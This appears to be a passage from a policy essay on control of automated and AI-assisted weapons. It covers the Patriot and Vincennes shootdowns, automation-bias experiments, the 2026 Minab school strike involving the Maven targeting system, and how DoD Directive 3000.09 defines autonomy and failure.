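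An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in the campaign and shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. A stricter rule can therefore prevent one kind of accident by stopping a weapon from doing what it was deployed to do.

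### What the Army already knew

There were warnings before both shootdowns. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, an earlier missile-defence system designed for nuclear war, when a mistaken launch would have been a minor worry. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies that Hawley took part in found the mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and crews were at first instructed not to use it. The Army thought Patriot did very well in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scuds, which arrive too fast for manual control, and it came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft and warned of trouble in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

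The Defense Science Board (2005) reached similar conclusions. The encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had insisted on a proper repair. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

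The Army accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system tracks aircraft by radar, displays them and guides missiles to them. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had performed as designed and that its data were accurate. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, but a sailor relaying the data reported that it was descending towards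 the ship.

The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian F-14 fighters also used, was heading for the ship, and didn't answer warnings. American intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the first detection, and had less than one minute to make that decision.

One operator also picked up an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14s. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had set the interrogator to cover the airfield, and the area it covered did not move with the airliner unless somebody changed it by hand.

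Navy medical officers suggested that the sailor who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects or misperceives information that doesn't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats trusted colleagues' reports instead of checking the true altitude on the console directly ahead. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that this officer's last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was low enough to attack even at its real altitude.

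The case strongly supports the tool view. Time's contemporary article *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported leaked findings that blamed the sailors, not the controversial Aegis system. A ban on automatic firing would have made no difference, since Rogers gave the order himself. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the crew of another American ship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. If so, a crew under less pressure could identify the aircraft as non-hostile from the evidence available.

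But the design of the displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched couldn't show altitude in real time. *Machine Failing* recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pressed in the 1970s for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not provide one, so during combat sailors had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads.

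A changed track number may also have misled the crew. *Machine Failing* discusses one reconstruction in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number then went to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Investigators never established exactly where the false reports of a descent came from. In any case, an alert about the changed number would have been a sensible safeguard, as would Jaffe's indicator. Crowe asked for work on a display of "ascending" or "descending" and on separating crucial information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

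The Vincennes case is also a problem for the rival argument, which relies on people to supply the understanding that a machine lacks, as Petrov did in 1983. Like Petrov, the sailors on the Vincennes had an idea of what an enemy would be trying to do, but theirs led them to report the opposite of what their instruments showed.

### Two ways to train a crew

Aegis and Patriot offer much the same range of automation. In both, a crew can identify aircraft by hand, let the computer identify them, have it recommend targets, or let it fire unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used the systems.

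Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, and training emphasised rote drills. The Navy preferred human decisions and assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track. They could do this manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. The Navy also warned trainees that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

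Patriot crews believed a computer that was wrong, an example of the excessive trust that psychologists call automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, so a person had approved firing at a track the computer had misidentified. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, misread correct data. A regulator who knew only how much each system could do on its own, or how little it understood, would have rated the two about equally and missed the difference in how their crews were likely to fail.

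The comparison is weaker as evidence about which training works better, because it covers only a handful of accidents in two services with different jobs in different wars. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it may reflect lessons from the Vincennes and not the training that its crew received. The manual's advice is also not very cautious. Under it, sailors who are short of time and can't get a correct IFF reply should assume that the contact is an enemy. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, but Crowe wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and that people still had to make that judgment.

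### A gun, a drone and some boats

Other well-known cases have much less evidence behind them. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control, killing nine soldiers and wounding others. The gun could operate under computer control, and early press reports suggested a software fault. The South African military's inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure, but people still cite the accident in discussions of autonomous weapons as a case of a robot gun going out of control.

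If the mechanical explanation is right, the Lohatla accident is not evidence about autonomy, and even a software fault would not mean the gun had goals of its own. The crew could not stop it in time. Physical stops on how far the barrels can turn, and a rule keeping people out of the line of fire, would have protected the soldiers whichever part failed. Militaries can adopt both precautions without deciding whether the machine has agency.

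In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government in Libya had used weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating soldiers the year before. The panel wrote that operators could program the drone to attack without a data link. It did not show that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in Libya or killed anybody there, although many news outlets reported the case as the first killing by an autonomous robot. The manufacturer said that an operator decides on each attack. Without knowing which mode the operators used, nobody can say what the drone did or whether a safeguard failed. The case shows that such a weapon had reached a battlefield, but not what happens when one acts alone.

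The drone boat accidents are better documented. In August 2025, Reuters reported, based on videos and interviews with a dozen people familiar with the programme, that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials worked on a software glitch, a second boat hit it at speed, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In another test some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

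Neither drone had a crew aboard, so the people supervising the tests depended on software and communications links. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters investigation, attributes the accidents to software problems, communication failures and human error. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a boat was pursuing a goal its makers had not given it. Two simple precautions would probably have helped: halting every boat in the area when one stops working, and physically disabling a drone's engine before towing it. The reports do not establish whether the second boat failed to detect the first, detected it too late or had no instruction to avoid it, and each of these faults would need a different repair. The Navy was testing to find such faults, and it found them before the boats were used in combat.

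### Human error and the tool view

Investigators mostly traced these accidents to what people did or neglected to do. None of the accidents requires machine agency to explain it, and no machine in the record set out to defy its crew. The cases are fair evidence for the view that talk of rebellious weapons distracts from ordinary faults in training and equipment.

Accident records give much less support to the claim that commanders were in control. Many people in different places made the errors: those who set the missile criteria, the planners who drew up the flight routes, and the managers who turned down Jaffe's indicator. Most had finished their work long before the accident, some of them years before. A commander can't direct a tool's behaviour through decisions that other people have already built into it. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly describes brittleness and opacity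 as "upstream design problems, not operator problems."

Whether investigators find human error also depends on where they look. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards of inquiry, usually made up of operators, tend to avoid questions that might implicate senior procurement officials. The official report on the Vincennes mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. The Army began studying Patriot operators' alertness after 2003, then widened the study to cover 20 years of the system's history and warned against blaming the operators too much.

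Blaming design can also go too far, since almost any accident has some earlier design decision behind it. *Machine Failing* tested its theory about software development on accidents that seemed to suit rival explanations, but it covers only four American cases. Even so, the distinction between operator error and design failure matters for policy. If operators were the whole problem, the armed forces could discipline or retrain people and leave the rules for machines alone. But most of the remedies investigators proposed after the Patriot and Vincennes accidents also involved changing the equipment or the procedures around it.

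### Too few cases and no count of uses

An accident rate needs a count of uses to divide by, and for most of these weapons there is no public count. The 2003 Patriot campaign is an exception, and even there the answer depends heavily on what one counts. The batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so the share of engagements that hit friends was

2 / 11 ≈ 18%.

Patriot batteries shot down two of the 41,000 friendly flights, or one in 20,500. If each of the roughly 60 batteries could have seen every flight, there were up to 2.46 million chances for a mistake, and the rate falls to about one in 1.2 million. A general might quote the lower rate and a pilot the higher one, and both would be right. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" and called the shootdowns regrettable in the same report.

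The error rate is also very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If the 11 engagements were independent trials with the same risk of error, a standard 95% confidence interval for that risk would run from about 2% to 52%. They weren't really independent, since both shootdowns involved the same doctrine and training, so the true uncertainty is larger. For Lohatla or the drone boats, nobody outside the armed forces involved can do even this rough calculation.

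Dramatic failures are more likely to be recorded than less visible ones. Nobody opens an inquiry when a ship's gun correctly doesn't fire on an airliner, or usually when the crew never notices a near miss. Researchers therefore keep studying the same few disasters. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines four sets of cases: Iran Air 655, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. These cases can show how an accident can happen, but not how often to expect one.

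Secrecy also limits what accident records show. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Texas television station, described how an Army investigation had kept the circumstances of both Patriot shootdowns from the public until then. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its classified report.

The accident details that do become public can be wrong. Crowe first said that the airliner shot down by the Vincennes was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The later inquiry found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Public databases repeat some errors and add others. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* says that the Patriot that killed White was a Navy system and that an operator fired the missiles.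 The system belonged to the Army and, according to Hawley, fired automatically. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), which has an AI-written summary, describes the drone-boat accidents as AI malfunctions and leaves out the human error.

Software that only recommends targets may appear even less in accident records. If an officer approves a mistaken recommendation, an investigator can record the result as the officer's error without mentioning the software. In June 2026, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the revised Directive 3000.09 would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by autonomous weapons.

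## Does approving each strike give a commander control?

Armed forces often respond to worries about AI by keeping a person "in the loop". Software may find and rank targets, but an officer must approve each strike. This seems to support the tool view, because a commander who can refuse any strike appears to control them all.

The power to approve is formal authority. It becomes effective control only if the officer can tell a bad target from a good one. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. An officer who approves 95% of the list, with no idea which targets are the bad ones, authorises 950 strikes, of which about 19 are wrong. The share of mistakes is still 2%. A better-placed officer approves 95% of the right targets but only 20% of the wrong ones. That makes 931 correct strikes and 4 wrong ones, or about 0.4%. In general, if a fraction p of the proposals is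 wrong, and the officer approves a fraction w of the wrong ones and r of the right ones, the share of mistakes among approved strikes is

pw / (pw + (1 − p)r)

If w equals r, this comes to p, and the approval has filtered out nothing.

### What makes an approval worth having

An officer needs time to review each strike. Kane and Chaudhry put the number of targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign at roughly 1,000. One reviewer working all 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds per target, while twenty sharing the work would have had about 29 minutes. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether they had time to do it carefully.

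Having time to check targets helps little without independent information. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong targets come from an out-of-date database, and the officer checks proposals against the same database. The officer still catches four of the other five, but approves those 15 as readily as the good targets, however long the check takes. About 15 wrong strikes go ahead, nearly as many as if the officer could not tell good targets from bad at all.

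The officer also has to know where the system tends to fail. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, the Maven system identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved in the more than two years since then, but an officer who knew only the 60% average would have trusted that version far too much in a snowstorm.

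Finally, the officer must really be free to refuse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves. An officer who followed such a procedure would not be showing automation bias, and retraining that officer would not fix the problem.

Israel's war in Gaza may be an example. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did too little to corroborate targets that AI had recommended. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program for finding suspected fighters, said operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, giving operators more time would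 have made little difference, because the important decision was what level of confidence to accept.

Even an ideal reviewer controls only what is on the list. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Approving strikes one by one guards against errors of commission, but not against errors of omission such as failing to strike a missile launcher that the program overlooked.

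### Experiments with good and bad advice

To test how people use such advice, Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten more images with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

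In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through them, and whether its answer was right.

People changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested. Those who knew least about AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among the best informed. A short training course could therefore do harm if it moved users from the first group into the second. The evidence on the best informed is thin, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

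In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

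Those totals include trials in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. For trials with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it gives these rates:

| Group | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.3% | 4.4% to 12.1% |
| Matched civilians | 18.2% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

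The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The matched civilians changed theirs about equally often with either adviser (11.7% and 11.4%).

The experiment can't show that training caused the difference, though the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes training can make human approval meaningful. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, about what they would have scored by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. And the cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit, not officers choosing targets in a war.

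The same experiment is less convincing as evidence that people trust AI too little. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that this "algorithm aversion" is much more common than automation bias. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they appear to have kept nearly all the cadets' trials with AI advice. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 519 trials, and Kahn and colleagues analysed 516.

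The count therefore still seems to include nearly all the trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice, so the true rate of aversion could be far lower than 44%. For the same reason, 8.3% probably underestimates how often cadets with the right answer gave in when the AI disagreed.

Too little trust is still a real danger, since an officer who ignores a correct warning can also kill the wrong people.

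Both experiments also probably make people look more careful than they would be in real use. The advice was wrong in half the versions of the test, so participants had no long run of good advice to make them complacent. A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

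Better software can therefore make reviewers less careful, which offsets some of the gain in safety. Suppose a program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 proposals and its reviewers catch 80% of them, so that 10 get through. If engineers cut the mistakes to 10 but the reviewers relax and catch only 20%, then eight still get through, just two fewer than before.

Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, because participants had no way to check the advice. The officers who approved the first American strikes on Iran may have been similarly unable to check the advice they received.

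### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Teachers had heard that the war had started and were phoning parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said that the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. Nobody could have seen the mistake and called off the rest of the attack in that time.

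Iranian officials first put the death toll at 168, and the local prosecutor lowered it to 156 in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March. A United Nations fact-finding mission later reached the same figures as Airwars, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The physical evidence points to the United States. Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the military base beside the school, with smoke already rising from around the school. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

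The government has not said so officially. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike" and described the school as an active base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In late June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

The school had indeed once been part of the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that it was less than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation, and had been inside the perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. After that, its use as a school was public. A Reuters investigation, republished by the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found years of photographs of the pupils online. Satellite images showed painted walls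 from 2018 and playground markings in the months before the strike.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The preliminary inquiry found that officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The military may already have had the information to correct them. In a July report that Airwars reproduces, the Associated Press quoted an unnamed American official as saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. The finding did not spread far enough between agencies to reach the people who prepared targets.

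Three sources told CNN that military officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the same CNN report as an account of a delayed review. The difference matters a little, because a commander may postpone a check for lack of staff, but bypassing it means choosing to go without it.

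Defense Secretary Hegseth had also weakened a safeguard by making deep cuts to the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the department to create in 2022. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped updates to the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. So the cuts did not create the bad data, though they may have removed people who would have found it.

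The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. Google left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now! The resulting Maven Smart System combines image recognition with data from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Before the Iran war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

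In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of Maven's part in the Minab strike, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Lists of proposed targets were prepared in minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. The military's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed the team's role.

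The evidence for these steps is uneven. Several news organisations, using separate sources, have reported that the targeting data was out of date, and the building's history makes this plausible. The claims that Maven recommended the school and that staff trusted it too much rest mainly on Bloomberg's sources. These are unnamed people with knowledge of an inquiry, who could be right about what the system displayed but still be guessing about why their colleagues believed it.

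Language models seem to have played a smaller part. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. Kane and Chaudhry describe a larger role for it, while the EconoTimes summary of Bloomberg's findings mentions only Maven.

The public still doesn't know who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, or what was on the screen. Those facts would do much to settle whether anyone had effective control. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a human made the final decision. That was an opinion, not a finding, but nobody has seriously suggested that Maven itself ordered the attack.

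The Pentagon has been slow to fill these gaps. Hegseth announced on 13 March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a fuller investigation. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. By comparison, when an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility within a month.

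### Would it have happened without Maven?

Defenders of the tool view can make a good case from Minab. No account describes any of the software as having an aim of its own. Officers set the coordinates, and the missiles went there. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* fairly summarizes its sources' views. Futurism noted that officials had told The New York Times the strike was human error, whatever the inquiry found about the software.

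The bad record was also older than the war, and an officer working from a paper list could have made the same mistake. Crootof (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, compares Minab with two earlier American errors, the Kabul strike and a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Crootof calls Minab "yet another preventable tragedy—with an AI twist." Both earlier strikes happened before American forces used language models to help find targets.

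All this supports the view that the machine had no intentions. But the tool view also depends on the claim that if the AI has no aims, the commander controls the result, and Minab is evidence against that claim. If the preliminary inquiry is right, nobody meant to hit a school. A person with full authority to refuse the strike approved it, and the result was not what that person wanted. The approval failed for lack of information, so the case would be equally strong evidence if Maven had played no part.

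Some people would dispute that the strike was a mistake. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". If an officer approved the strike knowing that the building was a school, Minab would be a crime committed with a tool that worked as intended, and it would not be evidence about loss of control. No published evidence shows that anyone in the chain of approval knew the building was a school, although the analyst's finding shows that someone in the military once did.

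It is harder to say whether AI made the mistake more likely. An outdated database entry does harm only when someone turns it into a target, and faster software lets staff turn more entries into targets each day. Suppose, for illustration, that one entry in 500 has a fault as serious as this one. A staff that prepares 50 targets a day would attack such a site about once every ten days, which leaves some chance of finding the problem first, while a staff that prepares 1,000 would attack two on the first day. At that rate, the 13,000 or so targets that the United States struck in Iran would include about 26 such sites. This can happen even if Maven introduces no new errors, as long as the checking of old records doesn't speed up too.

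That seems to be what went wrong. Semafor reported that human reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. A comparison of old and new satellite photographs would have shown them the new walls and the separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for one. The approval therefore met at most three of the four conditions. More time on the morning of the strike would have helped only if somebody had used it to check something other than the official record. The wall had been standing for about ten years, so there had been plenty of time to check before that day.

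Rules about autonomous weapons would not have helped either, because a person chose the target. A limit on how old the evidence for a target may be would have been more useful, as would a requirement that a civilian-harm specialist look at every site near homes or schools. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, similarly told Reuters that target lists should be reviewed regularly and more closely. Such rules are stricter, and they would make sense even if officers drew up every list by hand. The argument for adopting them now is that software has made the lists much longer.

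### More checking by AI

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Pentagon officials continue to stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike. The two statements are compatible because the officials are describing who has the authority to approve a strike, while the witnesses were questioning whether approval ensures control.

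Central Command's response suggests that it saw a problem beyond one officer's mistake. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the command has tightened how it reviews and updates planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The command has also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or a civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian life around a target.

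An automated check could help counter overreliance on AI, and the rival inference doesn't rule it out, because a program can notice that a supposed naval building shares its address with a school without understanding what a school is for. Some targeting experts favour such checks. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. Even a crude version might have worked at Minab, where the school had a website and a business directory entry.

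How much the new checks help will depend on their sources. Public maps and recent photographs can expose mistakes in the military's records because they are independent of those records. A program that rereads the same records more thoroughly can find contradictions between them, but not an error they all share. Maven also can't correct the official databases. If an analyst resolves a flag on one target and nobody updates the record, the same bad entry could appear on another list, much as the earlier analyst's discovery was lost.

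The number of false alarms matters too. Suppose again that 26 of the 13,000 targets have serious faults, and that the software flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Analysts would receive about 670 flags, of which only about one in 29 would identify a real fault. Tired staff might soon clear flagged targets by habit.

A target with no flag could be even more dangerous. An officer who knows that Maven has searched for signs of civilian use may take the missing flag as proof that there are no such signs, and stop looking. That would be an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their answers.

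## What does Directive 3000.09 assume about machine agency?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons gives no reason to make rules looser or stricter when estimates of machine agency are low, because none of its rules depends on machine agency. The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by what they can do after someone activates them. The words "intend" and "understand" appear throughout the text, but they describe commanders, operators and designers, never weapons.

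Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks signed the current one, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is departmental policy, not law, and its stated aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

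### Who selects the target?

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can by itself find and track possible targets, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as a person decides what to hit.

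The Congressional Research Service notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. An old weapon can therefore fall into the more demanding category while a more sophisticated one does not. Just Security considers the Harpy of the early 1990s arguably autonomous, since it attacks the radars it finds. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could correct their course, rank targets and detonate on impact even after losing their radio signal. But operators had picked the target groups on their screens, which is characteristic of a semi-autonomous weapon.

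A missile's category can depend on how its crew uses it. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that make it likely the seeker will detect only the targets an operator chose. If the crew fires it into an area full of radars that nobody has located, the missile selects the target and no longer counts as semi-autonomous.

The boundary is unclear in places. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one or whether the operator's selection has lapsed. Better image recognition wouldn't settle this, because the doubt is about what the operator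 selected.

### Failures that need no agency

The directive defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended or designed. It then lists causes. Every one of them can occur in a machine with no goals, and earlier accidents and examples supply a case for nearly all:

| Listed cause | How it can happen without machine agency |
|---|---|
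| Human error | A sailor on the Vincennes reports a climbing airliner as descending |
| Faulty interaction between people and machine | An officer orders Patriot launchers to "ready", forgetting or not knowing that the computers are in automatic mode |
| Malfunction | A mechanical fault makes an anti-aircraft gun fire out of control |
| Degraded communications | A drone boat stops receiving its operators' commands |
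| Coding error | A Patriot's timing becomes less precise the longer its computer runs |
| Cyber-attack or infiltration of the supply chain | An intruder alters the list of targets in a weapon's memory |
| Jamming, spoofing and decoys | A decoy gives off the signal that a seeker is set to find |
| Other enemy action | An enemy reprograms its missiles to feint left after years of feinting right |
| Unanticipated situations | Sunlight on clouds looks like a missile launch to a satellite |

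Directive 3000.09 lists human error among the failures that a weapon's rules are meant to reduce. This matters for the tool view because blaming an accident on the operator does not show that the rules were adequate.

The list is also open-ended, so it doesn't exclude agency. A planning program that found its own way around an instruction would have failed to perform as intended, whether or not it wanted anything.

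An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition, too, refers only to human intentions. It is harder to apply when operators misidentify a target. The Patriot crew in 2003 meant to destroy the object on their display, but not a British jet. If only the first description counted, the definition would exclude the accidents the directive most obviously exists to prevent, so the second must count as well. On that reading, the Minab strike was also an unintended engagement, assuming that whoever approved it did not know the building was a school.

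### The safeguards

The directive first requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. The Congressional Research Service explains this as broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person need not steer it or approve each shot. The Service also quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no single level for every case. This flexibility is sensible because a ship's gun facing a missile and a drone over a town need different arrangements, but it also makes the standard hard to fail. The rule also applies to design, so a weapon must allow judgment, but its users may still lack the time or information to exercise it.

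The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with its commander's and operators' intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask for more input. These limits are close to those that follow from the rival inference, and a small calculation shows why they work on a machine whose errors nobody can explain.

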